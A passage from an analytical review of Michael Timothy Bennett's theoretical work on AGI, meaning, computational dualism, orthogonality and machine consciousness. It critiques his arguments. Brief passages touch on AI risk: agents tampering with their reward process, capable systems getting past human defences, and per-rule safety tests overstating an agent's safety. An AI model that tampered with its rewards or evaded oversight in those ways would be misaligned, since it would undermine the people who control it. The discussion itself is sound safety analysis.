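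The definition of identity is also very loose. Any non-empty part of a − c may count, so if the robot's interventions all include the sensation of daylight, daylight could become part of its "self". Bennett offers arguments here rather than proofs or experiments. He assumes that w-maxing is optimal, so his conclusion also depends on all tasks being equally likely.

### Do language models mean anything?

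In *On the Computation of Meaning*, also from AGI-23, Bennett uses the same theory to explain communication. He starts with the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that a speaker means something by an utterance if the speaker intends the audience to believe it, to recognise that intention, and to believe it because they recognise the intention. Bennett wants to explain where such intentions come from.

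His explanation begins with manipulation. An organism that others affect does better if it can work out what they want, and better still if it can influence them. Once both sides do this, each has to consider how its own intentions look to the other. If they meet repeatedly, cooperation can benefit them more than deception, as in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Signals that mean roughly the same thing to everyone then become conventions, and eventually language.

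For this to work, the organisms must be able to affect each other and be reasonably good at learning and choosing. They also need similar feelings, experiences and preferences, because each interprets the other's actions by asking what would make it act the same way. Bennett argues that language models lack feelings and therefore "do not mean anything at all". He compares them to ELIZA, an early chatbot whose users attributed feelings to it.

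The argument doesn't support such a strong conclusion. The conditions describe when two organisms share a meaning, so failing them would show only that a model doesn't mean what people mean. To show that it means nothing, Bennett also has to assume that meaning requires feelings and that the model has none. But he accepts that reward functions could simulate feelings, and developers train language models with rewards. He replies that human-like feelings are much harder to simulate, which is reasonable, but he gives no measure of how similar the simulated feelings would have to be to human ones.

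He also suspects that language models learn needlessly fragmented representations. In February 2023, he asked Microsoft's Bing Chat about a little-known person with several jobs and hobbies, and it concluded that several people shared the name. The response illustrates his idea, but one query to an early chatbot is very little evidence for it.

The "incomprehensible horrors" of the title are agents that do mean what they say but have preferences so unlike human ones that people can't understand them. Such an agent's vocabulary might have no counterpart in a human body. People could misread its intentions, or suffer the effects of its actions without realising that an agent had caused them. This possibility is hard to reconcile with the more reassuring conclusion he reached in his next prize paper.

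### Computational dualism

*Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, which Bennett first released as a preprint in 2023, won the 2024 student prize. He argues that the idea of intelligent software is mistaken, because software does nothing until hardware interprets it. The same code could make one robot turn left and another turn right. René Descartes thought that an immaterial mind controlled the body through the pineal gland. Bennett thinks AI researchers have repeated this mistake, with software as the mind and a computer as the gland, and he calls their version computational dualism.

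He writes the problem as f₃(f₂(f₁)), where f₁ is the software, f₂ the interpreter and f₃ the world in which the system succeeds or fails. Nobody can tell from the software alone whether the system will succeed, because changing the interpreter can change the result. His main example is AIXI, whose optimality depends on its reference machine. Changing that machine adds at most a constant number of errors when AIXI only predicts a sequence, but the damage can be permanent when AIXI acts. An agent whose initial beliefs predict disaster from every unfamiliar action will never try one, so it will never correct those beliefs.

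This is a serious objection to universal claims about ideal software. It matters much less for ordinary programs, because engineers know what hardware they will use and can test the programs on it. The same language model gives nearly the same answers on many different chips.

Bennett's alternative builds on enactivism, the view that thinking happens through a body and its surroundings, so that when someone does a sum with pen and paper, the pen and paper are part of the thinking. He reorders the formula as f₂(f₃(f₁)), which makes the mind part of the environment and has the laws of nature interpret both. A system's body determines its vocabulary, and the vocabulary limits which policies it can have.

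To compare vocabularies, he defines the utility of intelligence for a task as the largest value of

|Ext(π)| − |O|

among the correct policies π, where O is the set of correct outputs. This is how much the weakest correct policy permits beyond the task, and the weakest correct policy in the vocabulary that maximises it sets the upper bound on intelligence. Utility peaks when the vocabulary contains every possible program, which no finite machine can achieve. Bennett concedes that beyond a certain point a larger vocabulary can raise the number without improving the policies.

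### Would the bound make AGI safer?

Bennett ends the paper by suggesting that AGI "will be safer, but more limited" than theorists have supposed. It will be more limited in the modest sense that a finite machine will fall short of an ideal with an unlimited vocabulary. But AIXI is also an ideal that nobody can compute, so its supporters already knew that real machines would fall short.

The bound does not show that AI would be safer. It identifies the best vocabulary and policy for a task, but it doesn't establish how capable the resulting system would be compared with people, who also have finite bodies and vocabularies. An AI becomes dangerous when it can get past the people and defences in its way, and that could happen far below the theoretical maximum.

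The bound is also about how efficiently a system learns from examples, and a system can be capable without learning efficiently. Bennett notes that a lookup table can make accurate predictions if it has seen every example. With enough data, an inefficient learner could become very good at breaking into computers, for example, and its owner could then run thousands of copies.

He also dismisses existing research on AGI risk because it is "based upon computational dualism". The work he cites, by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne, is about advanced agents interfering with the process that gives them rewards. An embodied agent could do that too, even if it weren't optimal.

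Computational dualism might be a reason for more caution. If a system's behaviour depends on its hardware and surroundings, a safety test in one setting is weaker evidence of how it will behave in another. But software's dependence on hardware also gives people something physical to control. Bennett doesn't develop either point.

### The AGI-25 survey

Bennett's survey *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* appeared in the AGI-25 proceedings without the expletive in its title. It adopts Pei Wang's definition of intelligence as adaptation with limited resources. One system is more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can, and more. This comparison avoids AIXI's dependence on program length, but it can't rank two systems when each can do something the other can't, such as a chess program and a translator. Bennett's benchmark is an artificial scientist,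 which would have to choose goals, plan useful experiments and learn what causes what.

He divides the tools for building one into search and approximation. Search looks through possible solutions until it finds one that satisfies a set of rules, as a route planner does with a map. Its answers are exact and checkable, but large problems quickly require too much computation, and search makes poor use of chips designed for parallel work. Approximation adjusts a model until its outputs come close to the training data. It handles messy data well and runs efficiently on those chips, but it is unreliable, hard to interpret, and needs enormous amounts of data and energy.

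Since their strengths complement each other, Bennett favours hybrids. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, used search to explore sequences of moves and neural networks to estimate which would win. He also counts OpenAI's o3 as a hybrid because it combines a language model with structured reasoning. Without a good theory, though, engineers may combine the parts in an ad hoc way.

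He proposes w-maxing as part of that theory, alongside simp-maxing and "scale-maxing", which means adding more computing power, data and parameters. The survey is therefore partly an argument for his own approach, and it repeats the incorrect figure of a 110–500% improvement. He calls the recent period of scaling "The Embiggening" and thinks its returns are diminishing. He writes that models like GPT-4 "struggle with novelty and always will", because there are few examples of anything new.

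His argument doesn't justify that "always". A shortage of examples makes a new problem harder for a model that learns inefficiently, but it doesn't stop the model from combining methods it already knows. The prediction also covers only scaled-up approximation, not hybrids such as AlphaGeometry, another DeepMind system, which combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning to solve geometry problems.

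## What does his thesis say about building conscious machines?

In his doctoral thesis, *How to Build Conscious Machines*, Bennett explains what he thinks consciousness is and lists the features a conscious machine would need. He did not build one because, he says, doing so "seemed like overkill for a thesis". The thesis has 13 chapters, most of them drawn from 13 of his papers, and combines his work on learning, causality and communication into a single argument.

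The thesis opens with praise from two anonymous examiners, in excerpts Bennett chose himself. One admired its "bold, independent thinking" but noted that some of the ideas had precursors. The other called it rigorous and original, though this examiner's praise is mainly for weakness as a principle of learning, not for the theory of consciousness.

### From survival to feeling

Bennett wants to explain where goals come from without assuming life or a designer. As the world changes from one state to the next, some things last and others disappear. The things that last include those that move away from whatever would destroy them. He calls this pressure the "cosmic ought" and offers it as an answer to David Hume's objection that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is.

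This answer is weak, because something's survival does not show that it should survive. Bennett partly concedes this later, when he treats social norms separately and says that the cosmic ought is normative only in that it discriminates between things. But his theory of consciousness needs only the more modest claim that natural selection produces organisms that approach some conditions and avoid others.

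He calls this attraction and repulsion valence. In Bennett's account, an organism first feels attracted or repelled and then has to learn what caused it, whereas researchers who study causes usually start with known variables and look for the causal links between them. An animal bitten by a dog, for example, benefits from developing a reaction that distinguishes dogs from other things. Bennett calls such a reaction a causal identity. An organism will learn one if its survival depends on the distinction and its body can express it. On this view, the world seems to contain objects and properties because organisms sort it by what affects them.

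A single cell is only attracted to things or repelled by them. A large network of cells has many attractions and repulsions at once, which Bennett calls a "tapestry of valence". Hunger and thirst may be equally strong for the whole body, but they feel different because they involve different parts of it. He argues that recognising something and valuing it are the same event in an organism, whereas a database can store a record and attach a value to it later.

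### Three orders of self

A fly has to know whether the room seems to be moving because the fly moved or because something moved the fly. It therefore needs a causal identity for its own actions, which Bennett calls a first-order self. He equates this with reafference, the sensory feedback that an animal's own movements produce. He thinks subjective experience begins with this self, because it is part of everything the organism does and consists of valence.

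A second-order self is an organism's prediction of how another organism sees it. A wolf that feints left to fool a rabbit has to anticipate what the rabbit expects the wolf to do. A third-order self is an organism's prediction of its own second-order selves, which helps with elaborate deception and with planning a conversation.

| Stage | What the system has | Bennett's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No behaviour that preserves it | Rock |
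| 1 | Fixed responses | Protein, computer |
| 2 | Learning without a unified self | Box jellyfish |
| 3 | First-order self, where experience begins | Housefly |
| 4 | Second-order self, where reportable awareness begins | Wolf, possibly the portia spider |
| 5 | Third-order self | Human, possibly the Australian magpie |

Bennett proves that an organism that chooses the weakest policies will learn a self of a given order if it needs one to stay fit and can represent it. The result depends heavily on these conditions, and the proof doesn't show that flies or wolves meet them. It also doesn't address what an organism feels.

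### Why he thinks zombies are impossible

Philosophers distinguish phenomenal consciousness, or what an experience is like, from access consciousness, or the information someone can use for reasoning and report. Bennett concentrates on report. To report something in Grice's sense, a speaker has to predict how a listener will interpret the speaker's intentions. That takes a second-order self, so Bennett concludes that access consciousness begins there. This definition is narrow, since an animal that compares two routes to food is reasoning with information even if it has no idea what anyone thinks of it.

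Bennett uses this definition to argue that philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that behave exactly like people but experience nothing, are impossible. To behave like a person, he reasons, a being must communicate meaning, which requires a second-order self. A second-order self requires a first-order self, which brings experience with it.

The last step is the weak one. The other steps describe functions, such as predicting a listener or recognising one's own actions, and someone can accept them all and still ask why performing them should feel like anything. Bennett says that a first-order self has a "quality", but he uses the word both for which parts of the body are active and for what that activity feels like. He explains the activity and assumes that it is the same as the feeling.

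In *Why Is Anything Conscious?*, Bennett and colleagues reply to this objection that it is a mistake to start with neutral information processing and then ask why someone would add feeling to it. They start with a living body, in which no processing is neutral. In their account, quality links a cause to its effect on the organism and motivates a response, so removing the feeling would also remove the function. They acknowledge that others had already argued that experience is functional, and say that their contribution is to explain how and why.

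This position is coherent, but it is closer to a proposed identity than a proof. It explains why organisms need internal states that motivate them. A critic could accept that explanation without agreeing that such states must be felt.

The thesis also describes a case that is awkward for Bennett's argument, in which a contraption of balsa wood and rubber bands learns all three orders of self and asks for food in a simple language. He doubts that it would feel anything. He also says that a computer with a causal identity for itself might be "a bit like a zombie", though not a real one because it would use more data and energy than a living thing. But if efficiency is the only difference, a machine could feel nothing and still say and do everything a person does, only less efficiently, and most people who worry about zombies would consider that close enough to one.

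### Why living systems adapt better

Bennett argues that living things learn from fewer examples and with less energy than current AI because they adapt at every level. In a typical machine-learning system, a model runs on a software library, which runs on lower-level code, which runs on a chip. Training changes only the model. In an animal, cells and organs adapt as well. Bennett calls this delegating control to lower layers.

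Delegating control means letting others make decisions, not just giving them work or resources. A government could give people the same amount of help as food stamps or as cash, but only cash lets them decide what to buy. Bennett also compares two peacekeeping forces in Bosnia in the 1990s. The officers of NORDBAT 2 had learned to act on their own initiative, and they prevented massacres. The Dutch force, which its government micromanaged, failed to stop one. The comparison illustrates his idea, but two military units are too few to establish a general law about adaptation.

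Bennett formalizes this as the Law of the Stack, which states that greater adaptability in one layer requires a weaker policy in the layer below. A layer's policy determines the vocabulary of the layer above, so a weaker policy gives the upper layer a larger vocabulary. The proof covers only cases in which one vocabulary contains the other. An animal and a computer have different vocabularies, so the law cannot be used to rank them. A fair comparison of efficiency would also have to count the millions of generations of evolution that prepared the animal to learn quickly.

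Bennett thinks too much control from above can break a system apart. If the constraints leave no policy that all the parts can share, some must break away and pursue their own goals. He compares this to cancer, which some biologists describe as cells becoming disconnected from the collective. For AI, he recommends giving the parts as much freedom as the task allows, and adapting the human institutions around an AI as well as the AI itself. He accepts that a system with too little control from above won't do what people want. He offers little guidance on finding the right balance beyond an analogy with racing games that slow down the leader and help those behind.

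### Can any goal go with any level of intelligence?

The strong orthogonality thesis is the claim that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal, so a brilliant machine could care only about making paperclips. Bennett calls it "clearly wrong". His proof against it builds on his work on computational dualism.

He first argues that success depends on the body. For any goal, an engineer could build hardware that achieves it whatever software is running, and for any software, an engineer could build hardware that makes it fail. He then holds the software and body fixed, which fixes the behaviour, and points out that this behaviour satisfies only some goals. He concludes that intelligence and goals both depend on embodiment, so they are not independent of each other.

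That doesn't follow. A car's top speed and colour both depend on how the factory builds it, but a fast car can be any colour. To refute the strong thesis, Bennett would need to identify a combination of intelligence and goal that no body could have, and he doesn't do so in his proof. He also confuses satisfying a goal with pursuing it. A chess program that plays to win satisfies the goal of an opponent who wants to lose, but it isn't pursuing that goal. Bennett concludes that intelligence is inevitably goal-directed, which supporters of orthogonality can accept, because the goal need not be a good one.

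Safety researchers can rely on the much weaker claim that a very capable system could have goals that harm people, so greater capability alone won't make it safe. Bennett's proof doesn't refute this claim. Even if embodiment ruled out some combinations of capability and goals, many dangerous ones could remain, and his own "cosmic ought" favours systems that preserve themselves. He also writes that designers would have to make sure an AI can represent human values and has an incentive to learn them.

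### The Temporal Gap

Suppose a computer simulated an animal cell by cell, including its valence and all its selves. A processor with a single core would update one cell, store the result and move on to the next. Every part of the animal's state would occur at some point, but the parts would never all be present at once. It is uncertain whether such a machine could be conscious, and Bennett calls this uncertainty the Temporal Gap.

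Bennett would bet that a conscious state can't be spread across time, though he admits he can't settle the question. If it could, he says, the balsa-wood contraption or a swarm of ants might be conscious, which he finds absurd. But intuitions about strange machines aren't very good evidence. Someone who knew only that a brain is a mass of cells exchanging chemicals would think it just as unlikely to be conscious.

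Bennett took a firmer line in the title of a 2026 workshop paper, *A Mind Cannot Be Smeared Across Time*, which made the question more precise. Imagine a window of time with two steps, and an experience with two ingredients: the smell of coffee, p, and the sight of the cup, q. Suppose p is true only at the first step and q only at the second. Occurrence requires each ingredient to be true at some step in the window, so it holds here. Co-instantiation requires a single step at which both are true, so it fails. Perrier and Bennett write the two conditions as

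◇p ∧ ◇q and ◇(p ∧ q)

where ◇ means "at some step in the window" and ∧ means "and". The second condition implies the first, but the first does not imply the second.

Bennett calls the two possible answers Chord and Arpeggio. Under Chord, every conscious moment requires co-instantiation. Under Arpeggio, occurrence is enough, and at least one conscious moment lacks co-instantiation. In the thesis he had said his two options were not mutually exclusive, because a machine that meets the stricter standard also meets the looser one. That is true of standards for building machines, but the newer definitions make clear that the two options contradict each other as claims about consciousness.

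### How big can a conscious moment be?

In *Spacetime Bounds on Consciousness*, Bennett derives a limit on the size of a system that can have one unified experience:

D ≤ κvθ

D is the greatest distance between the parts involved, v is the maximum speed of signals between them, and θ is the length of the window. The factor κ depends on which parts must communicate directly.

He assumes that any two parts that must communicate directly can exchange a signal and a reply within the window. At least one of the two signals then takes no more than θ/2 to arrive, so the parts can be at most vθ/2 apart. If all the parts must communicate directly, this is also the limit for the whole system, and κ = ½. If they communicate through a central hub, the farthest parts are two such links apart, and κ = 1. With a window of 20 milliseconds and signals travelling at 10 metres per second, the limit is 0.1 metres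 if all the parts communicate directly and 0.2 metres if they use a hub.

Bennett's proof of the limit uses only this two-way exchange, although he presents co-instantiation as a second assumption. The limit would therefore apply even to an experience spread across time, if its parts had to communicate within the window. It also depends heavily on the pattern of links. If 11 parts form a line and each communicates only with its neighbours, the ends are ten links apart, so κ = 5 and the limit rises to 1 metre. A signal would need 100 milliseconds to cross that distance, five times as long as the window. The formula thus permits a "unified" moment in which the two ends cannot affect each other.

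To see what the limit might mean for real brains, Bennett reanalysed published data on 15 primates from 14 species. The data give estimates of how long signals take to cross the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that connects the two halves of the brain. Crossing time rose in proportion to brain mass to the power of 0.224, and resampling the data gave exponents from 0.168 to 0.283. On this estimate, doubling brain mass lengthens the crossing time by about 17%.

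These crossing times set a minimum window for any experience that involves both halves of the brain. They don't test the theory, because the data contain no measure of consciousness. They are also estimates based on the thickness of nerve fibres, and the analysis doesn't correct for shared ancestry between species.

Bennett proposes a direct test, in which researchers would record a brain and look for periods when every ingredient occurs, but never all at once. If a marker of unified experience, such as a person's report, still appeared in those periods, co-instantiation would be unnecessary for that marker. But researchers would first have to agree on the ingredients and the marker, and a defender of the theory could blame a bad result on either choice.

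### Identity in language-model agents

Perrier and Bennett apply the same distinction to AI agents that combine a language model with software for memory, instructions and tools. The model retains nothing between calls, so the software has to supply the agent's name, role and rules each time. An agent might describe each of its rules correctly when asked, yet not have them all available when it acts.

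They propose two scores. Weak persistence is the share of time windows in which every ingredient of the agent's identity is active at some step. Strong persistence is the share in which all the ingredients are active at the same step, so it can never exceed the weak score. Suppose an agent's role is active only at even steps and its privacy rule only at odd steps. Any window of two or more steps contains both, so the agent's weak score is 1, but its strong score is 0 and it will fail at any task that requires the role and the rule at the same time.

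This is useful whether or not it has anything to do with consciousness, because a test that checks one rule at a time could make an agent look safer than it is. But even a perfect strong score doesn't guarantee that the rules were present together when the agent made its decision, since they may have coincided at another step in the window. Single-step windows would fix that. The model could also ignore a rule that is present. Perrier and Bennett leave measuring the scores on real agents to future work.

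### What this means for AI on present hardware

Bennett concludes that if consciousness requires simultaneity, contemporary computers probably can't be conscious, however intelligently they behave, because they don't bring the ingredients together at one time or allow the right kind of two-way exchange. The size limit isn't the obstacle. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a 20-millisecond window would allow a system with a hub to be 4,000 kilometres across.

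Computers hold many values in memory at once, and AI chips perform many operations in parallel. But Bennett argues that stored information is inert until a processor interprets it, and that parallel chips still follow sequences of instructions under central control. Whether a particular chip fails his test therefore depends on which physical events count as ingredients, and he doesn't specify them for computers. A high score for strong persistence wouldn't show that the chip passes, because one step of an agent can be an entire model call, which involves a vast number of separate hardware operations.

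On this view, a conscious machine would need different hardware, with a lasting physical structure, parts that adapt at a very low level, and a tapestry of valence that exists all at once. Bennett suggests self-organising networks of tiny particles as one possibility. Linking people to AI over slow connections would create what he calls "a bigger committee" rather than a larger mind.

If simultaneity is unnecessary, even a single-core processor could run a conscious program. Bennett thinks today's language models still lack the valence and bottom-up control that consciousness requires, but a future program could simulate both. He therefore advises anyone who wants to build a conscious machine to make sure it meets the simultaneity condition, and anyone who wants to avoid building one to assume that a machine could be conscious without meeting it.
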